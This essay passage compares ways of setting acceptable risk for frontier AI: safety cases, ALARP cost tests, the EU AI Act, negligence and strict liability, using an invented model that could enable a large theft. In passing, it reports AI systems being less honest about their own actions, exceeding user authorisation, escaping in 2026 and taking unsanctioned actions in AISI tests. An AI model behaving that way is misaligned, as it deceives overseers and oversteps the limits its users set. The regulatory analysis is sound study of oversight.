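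AI also differs from these industries in how severe the harm could be. An airliner crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground, and engineers can estimate the worst that a given reactor could release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity in a standard risk assessment would appear to be infinite. The risk would then be infinite at any probability above zero, so no safeguard could be enough. The paper suggests avoiding this problem by using the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, which replaces the borrowed limit with a cost test.

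Of these differences, adversaries and unbounded harm are reasons for a stricter limit than other industries have, while large and widely shared benefits would be a reason for a looser one. AI doesn't resemble those industries closely enough for their limits to set R, but the comparison can still expose a standard that is far out of line. For example, no licensed industry accepts a 10% yearly chance of killing thousands of people.

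### A nuclear limit applied to the invented case

Suppose a regulator nevertheless applies the American goal of 5 in 10 million to the model that could help a criminal cause a $500 million loss. Because the goal limits only deaths, the added risk is zero if nobody dies, and the model passes even without safeguards, despite its 4% yearly chance of a huge theft.

The regulator could try to convert the money into deaths. If it treats $10 million of loss as equal to one death, which is close to the values American agencies use when weighing safety rules, the $500 million loss equals 50 deaths. The expected number of deaths a year is then 2 for the unguarded model, 0.5 with package A and 0.2 with both packages. But the goal applies to the risk to an individual, so the regulator must divide these figures by the number of people exposed. For a reactor, those are the people who live nearby. For a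 cyberattack, it is not obvious whom to count, because the people exposed could be the customers of one small bank, the users of a regional payment network or everyone in the country.

| What the developer does | 10,000 people exposed | 500,000 people exposed | 300 million people exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases the model unguarded | 200 per million: fails | 4 per million: fails | 0.007 per million: passes |
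| Adds package A | 50 per million: fails | 1 per million: fails | 0.002 per million: passes |
| Adds packages A and B | 20 per million: fails | 0.4 per million: passes | 0.0007 per million: passes |

The entries are yearly risks per person, and the limit is 0.5 per million. The regulator can fail every option, pass every option or require both packages by changing only the number of people counted as exposed. Averaging over a whole country makes almost any loss look tiny. The nuclear goal avoids this by counting only the people near the plant, but a cyberattack has no comparable local population to count.

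The limit on core damage looks like a better match, since an accident can destroy a reactor without killing anyone, as the one at Three Mile Island did in 1979. The clean-up cost about $1 billion. The American limit is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The invented model would fail it even with both packages, because its 0.4% chance is 40 times too high. But the United States has more than 90 reactors, and if each just met the limit, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year. By that industry-wide figure, the model passes with both packages and narrowly fails with A alone. Nuclear regulation gives no basis for deciding whether one AI model corresponds to one reactor or to all of them.

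The French railway rule needs no conversion if the developer has an earlier model to compare with. If that model posed a 0.6% yearly chance of the same loss, the new one would fail with package A alone and pass with both packages. The result is clear, but if nobody ever judged 0.6% acceptable, passing shows only that the new model is no riskier than the earlier one.

### Safety cases

AI developers can also borrow methods from older industries without adopting their numerical standards. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft its safety framework, has called for AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. He means slow, careful planning and enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

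AI developers have adopted the safety case more than any other borrowed method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced it in 1965, when many industries proved safety by following detailed design rules. After a series of accidents, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking about whether its own system was safe. A safety case addresses this objection by requiring the company to explain why its system is safe.

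*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the components of a safety case. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a limit on risk. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence such as test results supports each claim. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model and with which safeguards. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer must show that its practices achieve the objective, so a list of good practices isn't enough.

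In the invented case, the objective could be to keep the yearly chance of the $500 million loss below 0.5%. The developer might claim that at most eight criminal groups a year will try the attack, and that with both packages each has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. Together these claims imply a yearly chance of at most 0.4%. Police intelligence could support the first claim, and attempts by hired experts to defeat the safeguards could support the second. The scope would limit the case to the model as the developer now offers it. If the developer published the model for anyone to download, or if twelve groups tried the attack in a year, the argument would no longer hold and the developer would have to make a new one.

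A reviewer can challenge specific claims in such a case, for example that the hired experts were as skilled as real criminals and had as much time. A bare statement that the model is safe gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. A safety case can show that a system meets a standard, but someone has to choose the standard separately, as with the 0.5% here. Buhl and colleagues offer, only as an illustration, the objective of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. A developer who replaced that figure with one in a thousand could write an equally orderly case.

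Safety cases are also less proven in their home industries than their wide use suggests. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics say that they can create false assurance. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe.

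### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. The usual justification for AI safety cases is that safety cases have worked in dangerous industries. That record doesn't support the AI version if it leaves out the techniques those industries use.

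Their main complaint is that much of the AI work concerns the decision to release a finished model, whereas an engineering safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. This AI work argues that the model is safe because tests failed to find anything dangerous. They note that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. An AI developer following this approach would record why it chose its training data and methods, what hazards it expected from them, and what it did in response.

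They also find faults in how researchers build the arguments. One published template uses test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but includes no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A model may fail to break into ten practice networks because it lacks the skill or because the testers gave it poor tools, and only an argument can explain why the second is unlikely.

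Another dispute is about when a company's culture can support an argument that its AI is safe. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases should be used for frontier AI and can help companies show that they have kept their Seoul commitments. Feakins and colleagues read the paper as implying that arguments from an organisation's culture suit only systems of low capability. Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the people around it. This seems right, but a good culture is weak evidence that a particular safeguard will stop a particular attack.

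The critique is fair about much of the early work, but it doesn't show that copying other industries more faithfully would succeed. According to the critique, many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering are likely to work poorly for AI. It also points out that engineers in other industries can derive detailed safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks. There is little evidence that safety cases work even in the older industries, so copying those industries exactly would still leave some doubt.

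### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

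The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how OpenAI makes decisions, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Before a training run, for example, staff would write down how it might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve it. By starting with training, OpenAI partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late.

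On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. In September, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to exceed what users had authorised.

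The blogger thezvi welcomed the September guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. thezvi reasonably worries about the reliance on lists, since a developer can complete every item on a list of known dangers and still miss an important one. A safety case requires the developer to argue that nothing important is missing. thezvi would also count an incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That would produce the near-miss data that Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting.

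OpenAI's process also lacks the outside judge that the nuclear and aviation models have. The company says its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review or oversee its decisions. In the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, a government agency sets the acceptable level of risk, and the company has to convince inspectors that it has met that level. A safety case that stays inside the company can still improve its decisions, but the people who would bear the loss have no independent judge of whether the argument is sound.

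## Reducing risk until the cost outweighs the gain

A fixed limit gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once its model is within the limit. If the limit is 0.5% a year and the model poses a 0.4% risk, a safeguard that would halve that risk for $1,000 is optional. A cost test would make that safeguard compulsory. The best-developed cost test is Britain's ALARP rule, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable".

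### The mine case behind ALARP

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner was liable for the death of a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure. The court read this phrase as narrower than "physically possible", according to a case note by the British legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

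Lord Justice Asquith said that owners must weigh a risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. They are excused only if they show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Coal Board had not shown this, so it lost.

The owner bears the burden of proof, so an owner that has never worked out what a precaution would cost or achieve has no defence. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could not excuse a missing safeguard by saying that nobody knew how well it would work. The court also held that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost deserves. Pipeline operators quote this passage in their own guidance, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

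The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty to employers in general. They must protect their workers and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as equivalent to ALARP.

### Three bands of risk

HSE combines this duty with a ceiling on risk. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, which divided risks into three regions. The top region contains unacceptable risks, which society would not put up with for long whatever the benefits. The bottom region contains broadly acceptable risks, comparable to those of crossing a road or taking a train. Risks in between are tolerable if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

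The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the duty to reduce risk at nuclear sites, holds that the duty applies to a risk of any size. People often think the cost test applies only in the middle band, but according to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, inspectors use the bands mainly to decide where to concentrate. They will not usually press for improvements to a broadly acceptable risk, though the law still requires an improvement that is cheap and effective.

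An operator can also do everything reasonably practicable and still leave an unacceptable risk. If ONR judges the risk at an ageing plant intolerable, it expects the operator to shut the plant down unless there is no safer alternative. By the same logic, using every practicable safeguard would not by itself justify an AI developer in releasing its model.

ONR holds every operator to the same standard, regardless of its size or whether it can afford the measures required. Under the same rule, a start-up with a dangerous model would need the same safeguards as Google. This prevents small firms from competing by taking larger risks, though it may also keep some of them out of the market.

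For familiar hazards, operators adopt the controls that regulators already recognise as good enough, so they rarely need to weigh costs and benefits from scratch. They can't use a cost calculation to refuse one of these controls unless their alternative works at least as well. For novel hazards, these controls are only a starting point, and operators must justify their choices in more detail. Frontier AI hazards would mostly count as novel.

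### How large a disproportion is "gross"

The courts have never said what counts as gross, and HSE has no formula for deciding it. When regulators do use numbers, they divide the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it prevents and compare the result with a "disproportion factor". Suppose a measure costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of a loss L by an amount Δp. With a disproportion factor D, the operator must adopt the measure if

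C ≤ D × Δp × L.

Plain cost-benefit analysis sets D at 1. American judges sometimes use a similar comparison, the Hand formula, to decide whether someone was negligent. ALARP sets D above 1, so the operator has to spend more than a dollar to prevent a dollar of expected harm.

The usual figures for D come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high. Inspectors still use these as rules of thumb.

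HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At British government values from 2003, which put a death at about £1.3 million, eliminating the risk is worth about £9,300 over the plant's life. Because an explosion is so unlikely, even with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend only up to about £93,000.

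The result also depends on which costs count. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that an operator may include lost profit but must subtract any savings from the measure's cost. The operator may not count costs to other people. This would matter for AI safeguards that block legitimate requests. If a filter stops honest security engineers from using a model, the developer can count the lost customers under ALARP, but not the engineers' wasted time. A cost-benefit analysis for society as a whole would include both, so it could reject a filter that ALARP requires.

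### The invented case under three cost tests

Package A costs $5 million a year and prevents $15 million of expected loss, while package B costs another $10 million and prevents $3 million. A third package, C, would cost $100 million a year and lower the chance of the $500 million loss from 0.4% to 0.39%, for an expected gain of only $50,000.

The table adds a stricter test, under which a developer must reduce risk "as far as possible" and cost is no excuse.

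| Package | Cost divided by gain | Plain cost-benefit | ALARP, factor of 2 | ALARP, factor of 10 | As far as possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| B | 3.3 | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| C | 2,000 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

All the tests require A, and only the strictest requires C. Whether B is required depends on whether the disproportion factor is above or below about 3.3. Locke's factors for the public fall on both sides of that number, so someone has to decide whether a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million theft is a high or low risk. The British bands don't help with this because they concern injury and death. The 1974 Act doesn't cover purely financial losses either, so a regulator who used the method for this theft would not be applying the law.

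Even with a disproportion factor of 2, the developer would struggle to justify leaving B out. HSE warns that the figures in such calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If a measure's ratio is less than three times the disproportion factor, the calculation is not a compelling reason to reject the measure, unless the operator has already used cautious figures. B's ratio of 3.3 is only 1.7 times the disproportion factor. To reject B with confidence, the developer would need a ratio above 6, so B would have to cost more than $18 million a year. Estimates of AI misuse are probably less reliable than estimates of chemical explosions, so an inspector who followed this guidance would probably insist on B.

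The developer must also assess each package separately. Together, A and B cost $15 million and prevent $18 million of expected loss, so the bundle passes even a plain cost-benefit test, although B alone fails it. A developer could also bundle a cheap, useful safeguard with an expensive one to justify rejecting both. ONR guards against this by expecting operators to start from the safest option, consider partial measures and combinations, and justify each step down to a less safe one.

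The main objection to a factor above 1 is that it wastes money. Spending $10 million to prevent $3 million of expected loss leaves society $7 million worse off on average, and the same $10 million might prevent far more theft if banks spent it on fixing their software. But a developer that doesn't have to buy B will probably keep the money instead of giving it to banks. A factor above 1 also makes more sense when the developer saves the money and other people bear the risk.

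### Pressure to drop the word "gross"

The tilt is being challenged in Britain itself. In the 2011 Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum*, a judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which requires only what is reasonably practicable. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took up this remark in November 2025. The taskforce recommended a new test of whether a measure is proportionate, taking the level of risk into account. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also argued, in the summary, that the government should define tolerable risk because regulators had become too cautious.

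The government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle, and in March 2026 it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. As an example of the caution the government objects to, its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) cites the target for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The government intended to finish the change by the end of 2026, but *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that by late September some clarifications, including those on risk definitions, were more than 90 days overdue.

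If "proportionate" came to mean a factor close to 1, ALARP would become ordinary cost-benefit analysis and would no longer require package B. An AI regulator that adopts the British rule should therefore state which factor it uses.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union faced a similar choice when it wrote Article 9 of its AI Act. The article covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model would have to comply, but the model itself is not covered merely because it is powerful.

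The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and required any remaining risk to be "judged acceptable". Taken literally, the first requirement has no stopping point, because a provider can always run another test or remove another feature. EU law on medical devices uses the same phrase but adds that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefits and risks, a qualification the draft AI Act lacked.

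In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2024), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino called the draft standard unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's version, under which the remaining risk had to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. They drew on negligence law and the rules for medical devices to interpret "reasonable". On this reading, a provider would weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it and the value of the system. They also argued that "acceptable" is a value judgment that companies can't legitimately make alone, so regulators should give detailed guidance and the people affected should have a say.

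The final text adopted neither version in full. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". That paragraph omits Parliament's word "reasonably", but the word appears elsewhere in Article 9. Providers must identify only known or "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and the whole article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate.

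This wording leaves it unclear whether cost counts. Package C is technically feasible, so a strict reading would require it, even though it costs $100 million for a gain of $50,000. But the legislators dropped "as far as possible", and one of the Act's stated aims is to support innovation, which suggests that they didn't want to require such spending. Some legal scholars conclude that Article 9 now allows a cost-benefit analysis. Even if it does, it gives no disproportion factor, so it doesn't settle whether a provider needs package B.

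Another dispute is whether a provider may justify a larger risk by pointing to a system's usefulness. Suppose two systems pose the same risk, but one detects cancer and the other decides on staff bonuses. It seems natural to accept more risk from the first, but the Act puts both in the high-risk category and has no explicit rule for weighing their benefits.

Cost tests are harder to apply to some harms under Article 9, which covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A provider can estimate how many qualified applicants a hiring tool rejects because of their ethnicity, but there is no accepted monetary value for the harm of each rejection. A provider that chose its own value could set it low enough to make almost any safeguard look too expensive.

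The courts will not answer these questions soon, because an amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### An AI system with measurable errors

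ALARP works best when an AI system does a narrow job and its mistakes can be counted. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. It compares the model with a human inspector who costs £350 per image and is assumed, to make the test hard, never to make a mistake. It also considers a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the images where the model reports one of the two more serious kinds of defect.

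In tests on 246 images, the model passed 2 of the 64 cracked welds as sound. On the paper's assumptions, an unrepaired crack costs an average of about £49,000, so a miss rate of 2 in 64 costs roughly £1,500 per cracked weld. On a sound weld, the model saves most of the inspector's £350 fee. The best choice therefore depends on how common cracks are. If cracks were the only defect, the hybrid would be better than the inspector when more than about 87% of the welds were sound.

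The calculation counts what the model gets right as well as what it gets wrong, and compares the model with the existing way of doing the job. The researchers could do this because they had test images with known answers and could put a price on each mistake. A developer has no such test cases or prices for a frontier model's worst possible effects.

### When the possible loss is human extinction

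If the loss L in the formula is infinite, any safeguard that lowers its probability at all has an infinite expected benefit, so no cost could be disproportionate, let alone grossly so. The formula also couldn't rank safeguards, because one that cut the risk by half would have the same infinite value as one that cut it by a billionth. Abandoning the model would always look better than releasing it, unless abandoning it also carried some tiny chance of extinction, for instance because a less careful rival took the developer's place. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss, and the formula couldn't be used to choose between them.

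ALARP, which Feakins and colleagues suggest as a way around infinite severity, still has that problem when treated as a calculation. It works better as a description of how engineers make decisions. British regulators rely mainly on reasoned judgment when applying ALARP and don't accept a calculation as the whole case, so an inspector can dismiss a useless safeguard without putting a price on humanity. But the inspector then has little guidance when a safeguard is expensive and might help.

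Economists avoid putting an infinite value on a life by using what people actually pay to avoid small risks of death. American agencies base their figure of about $10 million per death on this method. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

The economist Charles Jones applied this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spending 5% to 10% of national income each year could be worthwhile if the risk is spread over 10 to 20 years and the spending removes it completely. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality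 risk of about 0.3%.

Spending would probably not remove the whole risk, so Jones also modelled less effective spending. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion a year. On this approach, there is still a limit to the costs that are proportionate, even when the risk is extinction.

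Several of the estimate's assumptions are open to challenge. It treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 1% of the population, although only the first could end human history. It leaves out future generations, which makes it too low for anyone who thinks they matter. The weakest input is the effectiveness of the spending, because nobody has measured how much any safeguard lowers the chance of extinction. The figure is also for a whole economy, so a single developer can't use it to decide which safeguards to buy.

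ALARP's factor of 10 for high risks can't simply be applied to such an estimate, because it would raise the justified spending on a 1% risk from $100,000 to $1 million per person. Spread over ten years, that is $100,000 per person each year, which is more than the national income per person.

For a single developer, the result can depend on a probability far too small to estimate. Suppose that each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, a low figure that allows for poorer countries. Extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. If package B also lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion, its expected benefit would rise by $8 million a year to $11 million. This would exceed its $10 million cost, so B would pass even the plain cost-benefit test. If the reduction were one in a hundred billion, which no test of the model could distinguish from one in a billion,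 it would add only $80,000 and B would still fail.

Britain's HSE does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. Under that rule, a developer would have to show that the chance of extinction was below some ceiling, however expensive that was, before the cost test applied. A regulator that adopted this rule would again need a numerical limit and a way to check whether a model met it.

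## Reasonable care and strict liability

Regulators apply ALARP before anyone suffers harm, but no American regulator holds frontier developers to such a test. The first official to judge a developer's safeguards may therefore be a judge in a lawsuit, after something has gone wrong. The lawsuit would be in tort, the branch of law under which people sue for compensation for injuries, and the most likely claim is negligence. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonably careful company would have taken in its position. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes ordinary negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

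### What the victim has to prove

The victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by being careless, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. If any of these is missing, the claim fails, however poor the safeguards were.

The judge decides whether there was a duty of care. People generally owe one to anybody their actions might foreseeably injure, but courts make exceptions. For example, they have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers hold driving licences. The exception that matters most for cyberattacks is for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law requires care against such loss only in narrow circumstances, which could complicate a claim over money that a hacker stole from a bank with a model's help. The $500 million loss in the invented case is purely financial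 if the criminal only takes the money, so the victims might lose before the court considers packages A and B.

OpenAI is disputing duty in a much graver case. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed one of the user's accounts in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, because the duty the plaintiffs rely on applies to licensed psychotherapists. It also says the account did not meet the company's threshold for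 notifying the police. If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty, no jury will consider whether that threshold was reasonable.

To decide whether a developer breached its duty of care, a court compares what the developer did with what a reasonably careful developer would have done. A developer that made an honest effort or followed industry practice can still fail this test. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held that a whole industry can be careless.

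Breach can be expensive to prove because the developer holds the records. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by urging a child to commit suicide, the jury should be allowed to infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. Courts already allow this for accidents that rarely happen when people are careful, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. The inference would help less in the invented case, where the model does what a user asked and the dispute is about how good the safeguards should have been.

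To prove causation, the victim must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had taken care. Package A lowers the yearly chance of the loss from 4% to 1%, which prevents three out of four losses, so a victim of the unguarded model could argue that A would probably have prevented this one. Package B would prevent 60% of the losses that get past A, so a victim of a model with only A could make the same argument about B. But package C, which costs $100 million and lowers the chance from 0.4% to 0.39%, would prevent only one in 40 of the remaining losses. Even if a court thought the developer should have bought C, the victim could not show that C would probably have prevented the harm.

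The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind, though the developer need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. A developer whose tests show that its model can break into payment networks can foresee theft without knowing the thief's method. The thief's crime doesn't necessarily excuse the developer if the risk of such a crime is what made the release careless. Ramakrishnan notes that a California statute bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

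### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). After a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges, one barge broke loose, hit a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have called for help in time. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

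Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the answer depended on the burden of taking adequate precautions (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P), and the loss if it did (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. Since the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, he held that it was fair to expect the owner to keep someone aboard during daylight working hours.

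The cost of each added precaution should be compared with the expected loss that this precaution prevents. Taking P literally, as the whole chance of the harm, gives the wrong answer when a precaution removes only part of that chance. In the invented case, the unguarded model has an expected loss of $20 million a year and package B costs $10 million, so on the literal reading it would be careless to leave B out. But a developer that already has A gets only a small further reduction from B.

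Package A costs less than the $15 million in expected losses it prevents, so omitting it is careless. Omitting Package B is not careless, because B costs more than the $3 million it prevents. B lowers the yearly chance of a loss by only 0.6 percentage points, so reasonable care would require it only if the possible loss exceeded about $1.7 billion. A court could therefore find the same safeguards adequate for one model but inadequate for another that could help someone steal more.

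Negligence uses the same arithmetic as ALARP with a disproportion factor of 1, but the victim bears the burden of proof instead of the operator. If nobody knows how well package A works, the developer therefore fails the ALARP test but wins the negligence case.

A negligence court weighs an activity's usefulness to society, so it also counts costs to other people, which ALARP leaves out. Suppose package A also blocks legitimate requests from security engineers, which costs them $12 million a year. The full burden of A is then $17 million, more than the $15 million in harm it prevents, so the developer could argue that omitting A was reasonable.

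Withholding the model is also a precaution. With package A in place, the model still imposes an expected loss of $5 million a year. If its benefits to everyone, minus the cost of A, were $4 million a year, a careful developer would not release it.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and the instruction doesn't mention costs or probabilities. A jury that learned the developer had rejected package B to save $10 million might well find the developer careless, regardless of the formula's result. This makes negligence hard to use as a design standard, because the developer learns what was required only after the loss.

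### How statutes have used the test

Two states came close to writing reasonable care into their AI laws. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have required their developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm", and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance", which sounds closer to a guarantee.

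Critical harm included at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The loss in the invented case would have been just large enough to qualify if the payment network counted as critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. It gave no figure for an unreasonable risk, so a court could have used the Hand formula and required package A. The bill mainly added earlier enforcement to ordinary negligence, because the attorney general could have sued before anyone suffered a loss if the violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in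 risky settings.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The $500 million theft would have been too small to count as critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced this ban with duties similar to those in California's newer law.

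That newer law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Ramakrishnan points out that, according to SB 53's introductory findings, safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but the law does not impose a general duty to do so.

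The enacted laws therefore don't determine whether package A is adequate. They require a developer to install it only if the developer's framework promises it. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer could leave the $500 million theft out of its framework.

The disclosures may still matter in negligence cases. A published framework lets a victim compare what the company did with what it said a careful developer would do. A company would find it hard to explain to a jury why it broke its own policy, though doing so doesn't automatically prove carelessness. This risk might lead companies to promise less in their frameworks.

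### Liability without carelessness

Some activities remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. Under strict liability, someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage from flying debris no matter how many precautions they took. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that strict liability should also cover frontier AI, because safeguards cannot fully remove the risk that advanced models pose to digital infrastructure.

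American judges often consult the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the case law. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) gives six factors for deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous":

1. There is a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings.
2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
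4. The activity is not a matter of common usage.
5. The activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens.
6. The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

An article on Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' commentary, applies these six factors to the AI escapes of summer 2026 and finds that all of them clearly favour strict liability. It calls them elements of proof, which implies that a plaintiff must establish each one, but a judge weighs them together. Several also favour strict liability less clearly than the article claims.

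It is easy to argue that a model that can design a pathogen poses a high degree of risk, but harder to argue this for one that can steal money. Section 520 refers to harm to people, land and belongings, and Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. He thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack also causes physical damage. An attack on a hospital's computers would be a better test case than the hypothetical theft.

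The size of the likely harm favours strict liability for the most capable models, whose developers warn of mass casualties. However, incidents so far have caused modest losses, and a judge would have to rely on forecasts that experts dispute.

The best argument for strict liability is that care may not eliminate the risk. Mondaq reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, found 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten of 122 test runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so these actions occurred even though no barrier had failed. In the invented case, a 0.4% yearly chance of the loss also remains with both packages.

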